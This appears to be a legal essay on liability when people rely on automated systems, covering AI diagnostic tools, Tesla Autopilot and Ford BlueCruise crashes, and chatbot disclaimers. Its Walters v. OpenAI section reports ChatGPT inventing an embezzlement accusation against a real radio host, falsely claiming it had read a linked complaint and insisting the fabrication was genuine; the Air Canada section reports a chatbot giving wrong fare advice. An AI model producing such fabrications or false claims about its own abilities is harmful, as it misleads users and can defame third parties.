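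An earlier experiment tested whether people punish doctors for following unusual advice, as Price and colleagues had feared. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited a representative sample of 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed 1,356 responses. In the scenario, an AI tool recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug for ovarian cancer (900 mg every three weeks) or five times as much. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the choice harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same choice.

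Doctors who accepted standard advice scored 5.77, and those who rejected it scored 3.87. Doctors who accepted nonstandard advice scored 5.09, and those who rejected it scored 4.55. People therefore gave credit both for standard care and for following the AI, and a doctor who rejected the unusual dose in favour of the normal one gained no protection. Because the doctor's choice always caused harm, the experiment covers only doctors who followed wrong advice or overrode correct advice, and not those who followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice.

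Tacconelli and colleagues, who include all three of the original researchers, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They analysed responses from 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German doctors, who resemble the experts that German courts appoint. All three groups rated accepting standard advice above rejecting it, but rated accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice about the same. The German doctors were more lenient overall, and they rated following nonstandard advice as highly as following standard advice. Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice had shrunk from 1.90 points to 0.71. The researchers emphasise that the pattern held, but the size of the effect may not be stable.

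Real trials differ from these experiments in ways that could change the results. Mock jurors read a short text and answer alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and must persuade one another. The experimenters told participants in the chemotherapy studies that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which is often the hardest thing for a patient to prove. A real jury may also see the scan. Berlin observed that once someone points out an abnormality and laypeople can see it, jurors find it hard to forgive a trained radiologist for missing it. This would increase the radiologist's blame whether or not AI was involved.

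The researchers excluded about a third of the people who finished the 2020 survey because they failed its comprehension checks. Courts cannot exclude jurors on that ground, but the results held when the researchers included these people. The experiments also cover only cases in which a patient was injured, so they cannot show how often AI prevents injuries. They are decent evidence that jurors will hold it against a doctor who ignored a correct AI warning, but poor evidence of how many doctors will lose in court.

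### When not using a tool is the mistake

A patient might also argue that a doctor or hospital was negligent for not using an AI tool. The main precedent is The T.J. Hooper, in which tugs had no working radios and following the custom of the trade was no defence. Judge Learned Hand pointed out that a radio was cheap, that the government broadcast forecasts twice a day, and that other tugs that received the warning took shelter.

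Courts give more weight to medical custom than to the custom of tug owners, but they have sometimes overruled it. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a woman lost much of her sight to glaucoma because her eye doctors had not measured the pressure in her eyes. Eye doctors did not routinely test people under 40, about one in 25,000 of whom had the disease. The Supreme Court of Washington cited *The T.J. Hooper* and found the doctors negligent, because the test was cheap and harmless. Few other courts have followed the decision, and the state's legislature soon tried to restore the professional standard. English judges have a similar power under *Bolitho*, and in *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999) they found a general practitioner negligent for not sending a man with a head injury back to hospital for tests.

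Microsoft AI has produced some of the best evidence for applying this argument to AI. Berz notes that in results Microsoft published in 2025, the company's diagnostic system got up to 85% of a set of case studies right, while experienced physicians were less than a quarter as accurate. The system also reached correct diagnoses at a lower cost. If that difference in accuracy carried over to real patients, using the system would prevent more than 60 wrong diagnoses in every 100 such cases, so even an expensive tool would pass Hand's test.

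It is uncertain how far the difference would carry over to real patients. Patients in case studies do not forget symptoms or deteriorate while waiting for results, and physicians working from case studies cannot learn anything by examining the patient. Doctors would normally consult a specialist about a baffling case, so without AI they would probably do better than the physicians' scores suggest. Microsoft's tests also compared the system with physicians working without it, whereas a legal duty to use AI would normally require doctors to consult it. Some evidence suggests that consulting helps. Berz cites a 2025 study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI did better than either alone, because people and AI made different errors.

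Berz objects to basing a duty to use AI tools on their average accuracy. A tool that is more accurate than the average doctor may not be more accurate than the doctor being sued. It may also be worse for patients who were rare in its training data, so a general duty could help most people at the expense of a few. Adopting a tool takes money and training, and the English health service lists 29 compliance steps, 20 of them legally necessary. Berz would recognise a duty only for tools that have regulatory approval, are endorsed by a body like NICE and are transparent enough for the doctor to evaluate.

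Approval and endorsement are sensible conditions because they show that someone has tested the tool on real patients. Berz's objection about the average doctor is weaker. Negligence law often requires precautions because they help on average, and nobody asked whether a particular tug master could forecast the weather better than the radio. Her transparency condition may also be too strict if it requires the doctor to see why the tool reached each answer. Doctors have long prescribed drugs without anyone fully understanding how they worked, relying on trials that showed they were effective. For a tool with equally good trials, the doctor would mainly need to know whether the patient resembles the people in those trials.

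A duty to adopt AI is also more likely to fall on hospitals than on doctors, who rarely choose the equipment. In *Washington v. Washington Hospital Center* (1990), a woman suffered severe brain damage during surgery after an anaesthetist put her breathing tube in the wrong place. The District of Columbia's highest court upheld a verdict against the hospital for not supplying a monitor that would have revealed the mistake. Few rules required one, but other teaching hospitals had them and the anaesthetists' professional society had encouraged their use. Hospitals could face the same claim over an AI scan reader once a professional society recommends one and neighbouring hospitals have it. An individual doctor is most at risk of liability when the hospital provides an approved tool for the patient's condition and the doctor, unsure of the diagnosis, does not use it.

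## Drivers supervising partial automation

A driver whose car steers itself has only seconds to catch a mistake, but spotting one is much easier than it is for a radiologist, because anyone who looks up can see a red light or a stopped lorry. Courts therefore ask why the driver was not looking, and seldom have to ask whether the driver could have detected the danger. In recent cases they have also asked whether the carmaker encouraged the driver to think looking was unnecessary.

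### What the system leaves to the driver

The engineering standards body SAE International ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 system, also called partial driving automation, steers and controls speed at the same time. The driver has to watch the road, spot hazards, notice when the system fails and take over. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are both Level 2 systems. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways, but they must still watch the road. From Level 3 upwards, the system monitors the road. A Level 3 system does this only in limited conditions and prompts the driver to take over when it cannot handle the situation.

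American courts ruled on drivers' responsibility for automatic devices long before cars could steer themselves. In State v. Packin (1969), a New Jersey driver accused of speeding blamed his cruise control. The appeals court held that a motorist who hands a task to an automatic device is still driving, and is responsible if the device fails to do what the law requires of the motorist. In State v. Baker (1977), a Kansas driver caught doing 77 mph in a 55 mph zone said that his cruise control had stuck and that he had tried to switch it off. The court upheld his conviction. Courts elsewhere had excused drivers whose brakes or throttle suddenly failed, but the Kansas judges reasoned that those parts are essential to driving, while Baker had chosen to hand part of the driving to an optional device.

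Speeding is an offence regardless of what the driver knew, so neither court had to consider what a driver should know about cruise control. The rule still suits negligence well, because the driver chooses to switch the system on and can override it by touching the brake. Under Judge Hand's formula, the burden of watching the road is almost nothing, and watching it can prevent a death.

Cruise control is an imperfect comparison because it leaves the steering to the driver, who has to look ahead to stay in the lane. A Level 2 system also steers, which removes the task that kept the driver's eyes on the road. Driver inattention is therefore a predictable effect of the product, which gives an injured person a reason to sue the maker as well as the driver.

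### Benavides v. Tesla

The fullest American ruling on what a driver should know about a Level 2 system is the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued in June by Judge Beth Bloom of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida. George McGee had bought a 2019 Tesla Model S partly to help with a 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo. On the night of 25 April 2019 he was driving with Autopilot on, a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with little lighting. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph.

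McGee dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it never sounded an alarm or used its emergency brakes. "I wasn't looking," McGee told the emergency operator. He later accepted that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash.

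Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon sued Tesla. The company asked Judge Bloom for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial if no reasonable jury could decide for the other side. To rule on the claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers, she first had to decide whether it owed them a warning. In Florida a manufacturer need not warn of a danger that is obvious to a reasonable person or that the user already knows. Constructive knowledge therefore favours the manufacturer here, since it need not tell users what they should already know.

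Tesla argued that every licensed driver knows the danger of not watching the road. Bloom thought the question was instead whether it was obvious that relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was dangerous, and concluded that reasonable people could disagree. In an ordinary car, looking at the floor at 60 mph is plainly reckless, since nothing else will steer or brake. A driver who believes the car will do both sees much less risk in looking down.

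One of Judge Bloom's reasons was the name "Autopilot". Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, testified that it could make drivers overconfident about what the car could do. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, had reached a similar view and noted that other makers generally used more cautious words such as "assist". A survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. Bloom called that a significant number, although it is only 7%, and Cummings conceded that she had no scientific study showing that the name confused people. The evidence about the name was fairly thin, but Bloom had to decide only whether a jury should hear it.

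Bloom put more weight on what Tesla had said. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had claimed that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers and that the system could have saved about half a million people if everyone had it. Two days before the crash, Musk said that Tesla would need to check for hands on the wheel for at least another six months or so, but that monitoring drivers would not help much once the system was far more reliable than a human. Nobody showed that McGee had heard any of this, but Bloom held that it did not matter, because the test of obviousness concerns a reasonable person, who would have heard what Tesla was telling the public.

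Tesla replied that McGee, at least, had known the danger. He had testified that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that it was his job to notice stop signs. But he also said he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Bloom compared him to a ship's captain who accepts responsibility for the voyage while trusting the first mate to step in. A jury could find that McGee knew he was responsible for driving but did not understand the system's limits.

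A jury could find McGee careless based only on his knowledge that he had to watch the road. To decide whether Tesla should have warned him, it also had to consider what he and other drivers thought the car would do if they looked away.

Bloom then turned to Tesla's warnings. When McGee first enabled the steering feature, Tesla told him on the screen to use it only if he was willing to pay close attention and take over at any time. Each time he switched it on, he saw another message telling him to keep his hands on the wheel. Neither message mentioned the risk of injury. Bloom considered them closer to instructions than warnings, and in Florida an instruction alone does not meet the duty to warn.

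The owner's manual warned of a crash much like McGee's: the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially above 50 mph, and depending on it to avoid a collision could lead to serious injury or death. McGee had never opened the manual, and in Florida a user who has not read a warning usually cannot claim that it was inadequate, unless the maker's own conduct is the reason it went unread. Tesla supplied the manual on the car's touchscreen, and Cummings testified that drivers would find the warnings hard to reach. Bloom left it to the jury to decide whether this was why McGee had not read them.

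He testified that he would probably have expected the car to stop even after reading the warnings. This supports both sides. If it is true, the warnings may have been worded too weakly, but making the manual easier to find might not have helped.

McGee's record with the car also helped both sides. Autopilot locks a driver out for the rest of a trip after repeated inattention, and this had happened to him 23 times in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On his last trip he had already been locked out once and was one chime away from a second lockout. These lockouts gave him very clear notice that he was misusing the system. Tesla's computers had recorded the same events, but the company had not restricted his use or offered him training.

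Tesla's other main argument was that McGee alone had caused the crash. He had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator, and about a minute before the impact the dashboard had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. The plaintiffs' experts agreed that people drop phones in every kind of car, that other drivers run the same stop sign without Autopilot, and that an attentive driver would have avoided the collision. Tesla also argued that, under the SAE guidance, the driver decides when and where to use a Level 2 system, and that no car sold in 2019 could have stopped in time.

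The plaintiffs answered that Tesla could have limited where Autopilot worked. The manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, but the feature also worked on Card Sound Road. General Motors already limited its rival system, Super Cruise, to suitable roads. Bloom held that an injury can have more than one substantial cause, and that a jury could find that Tesla's design had made drivers complacent. She sent the defective design and failure-to-warn claims to trial.

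The judge dismissed a claim that McGee's car had a manufacturing defect, because there was no evidence of one. She also rejected a claim for negligent misrepresentation, because neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said. That claim is therefore of little use to people injured because someone else trusted a machine too much, however misleading the advertising was.

### The verdict and what came after

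On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to roughly $243 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. Tesla had refused their offer to settle for $60 million.

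In February 2026 Bloom declined to order a new trial or overturn the verdict, which she found the evidence more than supported. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court in Atlanta. A Chinese news report, 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), describes a brief supporting Tesla that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed on 9 July. They want the court to throw out the verdict or, failing that, cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which they say is the limit under Florida law. They argue that excessive punitive awards discourage useful innovation.

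The amount such a limit would save Tesla depends on which number the court triples. Tripling Tesla's own share gives about $128 million, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. Tripling the full $129 million gives $387 million, and the award would stand. The appeal was still open in July. A bill in the Florida Senate to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems stalled in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can bring it back.

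Tesla had won earlier trials over Autopilot. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb. Jurors told reporters that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car could not drive itself. That October a jury in Riverside, California, found no manufacturing defect in a Model 3 that had left a motorway and hit a tree, killing the driver, Micah Lee, and badly injuring two passengers. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that nobody could show that Autopilot was on.

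Differences between the cases help explain the verdicts. Hsu was suing over her own injuries, so the warnings she had received counted directly against her, while the people hit on Card Sound Road had never agreed to any terms. In Riverside it was uncertain whether the system was running, whereas the Miami jury saw evidence from the car that it had detected the hazards and had not responded. Three verdicts are too few to predict how another jury would decide.

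Since then Tesla has settled several cases. In April 2024, just before trial, it settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in 2018 while playing a game on his phone with Autopilot on. In September 2025, weeks after the Miami verdict, it settled two California suits over crashes in 2019, including one by the family of 15-year-old Jovani Maldonado. The terms are confidential. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing, so the settlements are weak evidence of who was at fault.

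### Two Ford crashes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, studied two crashes, eight days apart in 2024, involving 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es with hands-free BlueCruise switched on. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) shows that a driver can satisfy a car's monitoring system while paying almost no attention to the road.

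On 24 February 2024 in San Antonio, Texas, a driver going about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, and the Honda's driver died. The road was straight and lit, so he had a view of the Honda for about 12 seconds, and a driver ahead of him had changed lanes to avoid it. He had been following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 second, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds in between.

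The car's camera tracked the driver's eyes throughout, but the system alerted him only after he had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. The software therefore classed him as attentive, though it had warned him twice in the previous half-minute, when he looked away for longer. The NTSB calculated that he spent between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road.

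At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old driver in Philadelphia hit a Hyundai that had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota in the left lane of a motorway. The drivers of both stopped cars died. She was doing 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit, and investigators estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the legal limit of 0.08. At 45 mph she would have had nearly eight seconds to see the Hyundai, instead of about five.

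The monitoring system recorded with high confidence that she was looking at the road for those last five seconds. But a photograph from its camera shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone. Each time, the system recorded that he was watching the road.

In its manual, Ford told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times and advised them not to use hand-held devices. It warned that the cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system and that the car might not detect vehicles without tail lights at night. But it left out the important fact that above 65 mph the cruise control would not slow down for a stationary vehicle. Ford designed it that way because at high speed the sensors can mistake a bridge or a sign for a stopped car, and braking hard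 for no reason is also dangerous. Ford told investigators that it would not have expected the emergency brakes to respond in these conditions either.

Both drivers were going faster than 65 mph. Nothing in the manual indicated that the car would not slow for what was ahead, but both had every reason to know they should be watching the road. Under the reasoning in *Benavides*, the manual's omission does little to excuse the drivers, but it could matter a great deal if the victims' families sued Ford for failing to warn.

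The NTSB concluded that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either crash. That is convincing for the San Antonio driver, who had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and shown that he understood BlueCruise. The evidence about the Philadelphia driver is much weaker, since investigators never interviewed her and could not establish how much experience she had. She told police that the car had been in "auto drive" mode. Both cases still fit the board's view that drivers come to trust a system through uneventful use. They learn that it handles an empty straight road and stop expecting the situation it cannot handle.

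The board asked Ford to make its monitoring add up repeated short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at a phone in the driver's line of sight from looking at the road beyond it, and issue alerts soon enough to limit the time spent looking away. It also wants BlueCruise to work only with automatic emergency braking enabled and to allow less speeding. Drivers could switch off the emergency braking while using BlueCruise. Even Ford's optional speed-limiting feature let them set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit.

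The board recommended that the Department of Transportation write guidelines for Level 2 systems and that NHTSA require effective driver monitoring in every new car that has one. It also asked NHTSA to require these cars to record what the system was doing before a crash and to notify the manufacturer when a crash happens. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and the module that should have stored the BlueCruise data had recorded nothing. Courts depend on such records to decide what a driver saw and what the car signalled.

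As of March 2026 the United States had no performance standard for driver monitoring in cars, though NHTSA has been researching the subject. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that happen while a Level 2 system is in use. In 2025 it dropped a plan to consider making cars record more data about these systems. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

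Euro NCAP, a European car-rating programme, goes further for cars seeking its top safety ratings. Their monitoring must treat drivers as distracted if they look away for a total of ten seconds in any thirty, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver would probably have counted as distracted before he reached the Honda. American drivers depend on whatever monitoring the carmaker has chosen, and few are likely to know how it works.

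### Criminal cases

Prosecutors usually have to prove more than ordinary carelessness. In many American states, criminal negligence means failing to notice a serious risk when that failure departs grossly from what a reasonable person would do. A driver can therefore be convicted for missing a risk they should have known about, but only if it was very obvious.

The best-known American conviction of a driver using partial automation followed a crash in Gardena, near Los Angeles, in December 2019. Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S left a motorway on Autopilot, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

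Rafaela Vasquez was a safety operator in an experimental Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Police said she had been streaming a television show on her phone, which she denied. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber's system was designed to do more than a Level 2 system, but Vasquez's job was the same as a Level 2 driver's, except that she was trained and paid to do it. Ignorance of the system's limits would have been a poor defence, since Uber employed her because the system might fail.

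A driver can commit an offence without hurting anyone. In 2018 an English court banned a man from driving for 18 months after he pleaded guilty to dangerous driving. He had moved to the passenger seat of his Tesla on the M1 motorway with Autopilot on.

In September 2024 Pennsylvania prosecutors charged the driver in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash with offences that included homicide by vehicle while under the influence. The charges have not yet been proved. Alcohol and speed are central to the allegations. Prosecutors could prove their case without showing what she should have known about BlueCruise, and her trust in the system would be unlikely to help her.

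Sometimes the car's data suggest that the driver, not the system, was in control. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Tesla Model 3 that crashed into a home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. If that is right, the case is more like an ordinary crash than like Riad's, and what the driver knew about Autopilot matters much less. McGee had also pressed the accelerator, but more gently, so the car kept steering itself.

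### Statutes that say what a driver must notice

Germany's Road Traffic Act includes a form of constructive knowledge. Section 1b, added in 2017, covers highly and fully automated driving, roughly Levels 3 and 4. A driver using such a system may turn away from the traffic and the controls but must stay alert enough to take back control. The driver must do so without delay when the system issues a takeover request. The same applies when the driver recognises, or must recognise because of obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer exist.

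The second duty applies even if the car gives no warning. A driver reading e-mail doesn't have to notice a faded lane marking, but other drivers sounding their horns, or the car braking hard on an empty road, would presumably count as obvious. The duty is closer to "reason to know" in American law than to "should know", because the driver must draw the right conclusion from signs already present but does not have to look for them.

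Germany's Section 1a requires the system to alert drivers when they use it in a way that its description does not allow. Tesla's Autopilot let McGee use its steering feature on a road for which the manual did not recommend it, without alerting him. However, the German provisions would not have covered him, because a Level 2 driver is never allowed to look away.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" once the government has authorised the vehicle as self-driving and its system is engaged. A user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives, but must still be fit to drive. If the car issues a "transition demand", they have a set time to take control, and the immunity ends when that time runs out.

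A British user-in-charge can generally wait for the car's alert before taking over, whereas a German driver has to react to obvious trouble unprompted. The British rule is clearer, and it suits people, who are bad at watching for rare events. But it depends more on the car detecting its own failures, so a fault the car misses may go uncorrected even if the person inside could see it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for the driving instead of the user-in-charge, and the government expected to have the scheme fully in force in the second half of 2027.

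Neither country gives this protection to Level 2 drivers. In the UK a vehicle does not count as driving itself if someone has to monitor it and be ready to intervene immediately. A driver who mistakes a Level 2 car for a self-driving one could therefore commit a crime by reading, while believing it was legal. For that reason the British Act also lets ministers reserve certain words for authorised vehicles, and makes it an offence to market other vehicles in a way likely to confuse people about whether those vehicles can drive themselves.

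### Misleading names

California has addressed the same problem through consumer law. Since 2023, a state statute has barred makers and dealers from naming or describing a partial automation feature in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car is autonomous. They must also give buyers a distinct notice of what the feature can and cannot do, at delivery and with relevant software updates. Drivers who have received this notice will find it harder to claim ignorance, and companies will have a weaker case for blaming the driver if they did not provide it.

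California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 an administrative law judge agreed and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department put the penalty on hold and gave Tesla time to change its marketing. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and that it would not suspend the licences. Tesla then sued to overturn the finding that its advertising had been false.

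The California ruling does not prove that the name caused any particular crash. Drivers form their ideas of a car from many sources, including their own experience driving it. In a survey that the NTSB cites, the share of owners comfortable treating their Level 2 systems as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% depending on the make. Names may explain part of that gap, but the systems also differ in how they steer and how often they prompt the driver.

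Buyers have also sued Tesla. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that the company wants a federal appeals court to break up class actions by owners who say it deceived them about what their cars could do. Tesla argues that nobody has shown that every class member saw the disputed statement on its website. That objection is a serious one when buyers want their money back because of what they read. It failed in Miami because the failure-to-warn claim depended on what a reasonable driver would have thought, so the jury could consider Tesla's public statements whether or not McGee had heard them.

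## Members of the public and the disclaimers on chatbots

Anyone can use a chatbot without a licence or training. Often the company's only warning about the chatbot's limits is a line of small print near the text box, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes." Chatbot makers argue that this line, together with their terms of use, puts every user on notice. If they are right, a user who acts on a wrong answer without checking it should have known better, however convincing the answer was.

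A chatbot's disclaimer matters in two kinds of lawsuit. A user who followed a wrong answer may sue for the resulting loss, and the company will reply that relying on the answer was unreasonable. Or a person may sue for defamation because the chatbot produced a falsehood about them. The court then has to decide how a reasonable reader would have understood the falsehood, so the person's claim can fail because of what the court assumes users know about chatbots, even if that person never used the chatbot.

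### Walters v. OpenAI

Frederick Riehl edits AmmoLand.com, a gun-rights news site, and in 2023 he sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. On 3 May that year the foundation sued Robert Ferguson, then attorney general of Washington state, over his office's investigation of the group. Riehl had seen a press release about the suit, with a link to the complaint, before he asked ChatGPT for a summary. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) sets out his prompts in order.

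Riehl first pasted in sections of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them correctly. In a new conversation he pasted only the web address and asked ChatGPT to list the accusations. It replied that it had no access to the internet and could not read documents. When Riehl entered the address again, ChatGPT apologised and described a suit accusing the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer of embezzlement. He asked once more whether it could read the link. It said yes and named the accused as Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host and a friend of Riehl's for more than a decade. When Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, ChatGPT wrote one. Walters had never held either post, and the real complaint did not mention him.

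Riehl searched the web for accusations against Walters and found none. He looked up the case number ChatGPT had given and found that it belonged to an unrelated case. He asked ChatGPT for news reports, and it responded that its knowledge ended in September 2021. He then called Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, who told him the story was "completely made up". When Riehl asked ChatGPT to explain, it still responded that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), he knew within an hour and a half that the summary was false. He never published it. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts and could not reproduce the error.

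OpenAI had warned Riehl several times. According to another OpenAI filing in the case, a notice at login described the system as "not intended to give advice". A line under the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." In its terms of use, OpenAI told users to evaluate the accuracy of the output. Riehl had accepted those terms in January and again on the day itself, when he upgraded to the paid version. He also knew from experience that ChatGPT could be wrong, because it had earlier given him answers that he called "flat-out fictional".

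Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds, each enough to end the case. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if someone could reasonably understand it as describing "actual facts" about the plaintiff, and Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output that way. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman quotes her reasoning that a user like Riehl, who knew that ChatGPT could give fictional answers and had received repeated disclaimers, would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it".

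Cason's second ground was that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it was at fault to the higher standard a public figure has to prove. Walters had argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot that OpenAI knew would make things up. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability. She counted the company's "robust and recurrent warnings" as part of its reasonable care, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025). Her third ground was that Walters could not recover damages, because he had admitted that the episode did him no harm.

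### What Riehl knew and what a disclaimer could tell him

As her first ground, Cason held that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact, which concerns constructive knowledge, and that Riehl himself did not believe it, which concerns actual knowledge. Several kinds of evidence supported these findings, and few users would have every kind.

| What Riehl had to go on | How it informed him | Would a typical user have it? |
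|---|---|---|
| The real complaint and a press release about it | He could see that the summary was wrong | Only if they already knew the subject |
| Earlier fictional answers | He knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up | Only after similar experience |
| ChatGPT's replies that it could not open the link and that its knowledge ended in 2021 | A warning about this particular request | Rarely now, because most chatbots can search the web |
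| The line under the text box, the login notice and the terms of use | A general warning | Yes |

A user who has only the general warning is in a much weaker position than Riehl, and the ruling does not decide whether the warning alone would have been enough. It is also a single trial judge's decision and binds no other court. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, notes that Cason did not set a test of the "reasonable AI user" and gave significant weight to Riehl's familiarity with ChatGPT. The ground about OpenAI's care applies more widely, because if warnings help to show that the company was careful, they do so whoever is reading.

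Riehl may also have disbelieved the output less firmly than the court found. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) cites Riehl's testimony that the output was "very convincing" and that he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl had asked his business partner for advice, and the partner agreed that the story could be true. OpenAI's version is compatible with this. Riehl saw at once that the output did not describe the suit he had asked about, but for a time he suspected that it described another real suit, which ChatGPT had found in files that were not public. OpenAI argued that no reasonable user could have thought so. A judge deciding whether to skip a trial is supposed to read the evidence in favour of the side opposing the motion, so this looks like a question for a jury, although Walters would still have lost on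 damages.

Riehl also testified that he had not believed ChatGPT's reply that it could not reach the internet, because it then wrote as if it could. This was the most useful warning he received, since it concerned the link he was asking about, but the chatbot's next answer contradicted it.

### Whether disclaimers could end these claims

Goldman worries that if a disclaimer can cancel liability for defamation, "this litigation genre is moot", since a company can attach one to every answer. He adds that the suit was too weak to give much guidance, and that the court measured OpenAI's care against an industry standard that OpenAI, as the biggest company in the field, largely sets.

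Walters's brief made a similar argument, comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says she doesn't know whether a story is true and then tells it anyway. It relied on *Smith v. Stewart*, a Georgia appeals decision holding that calling a book a novel does not protect the author if readers could reasonably take a passage as fact about a real person. The comparison with a novel is a good one because the label on the cover applies to every page, just as a chatbot's notice applies to every answer, and the Georgia court still judged the passage itself.

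Clay Calvert defends the ruling in AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025). He argues that it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors, and encourages journalists to verify what chatbots produce. If a newspaper prints a false claim made up by a chatbot, the victim can still sue the newspaper. That is a fair answer when a journalist stands between the chatbot and the public, but it works less well when an employer looks up a job applicant, sees an invented conviction and hires someone else without saying why. The applicant may never find out, and the employer, unlike the newspaper, has published nothing.

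Tedone expects disclaimers to lose force as people come to trust AI more. They could also gain force, because it is now harder for users to claim they didn't know about hallucinations. But the best models now make things up far less often than GPT-3.5, the model Riehl used, so believing any one answer has become more reasonable.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. It suggested that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. It also linked to a page on the same website that contradicted this advice, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, and Air Canada refused him the refund.

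Moffatt brought a claim for negligent misrepresentation to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Air Canada argued that he could have found the correct policy himself, and that the chatbot was a separate legal entity (Mondaq, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). In February 2024 tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected both arguments. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another, and he called the separate-entity argument "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

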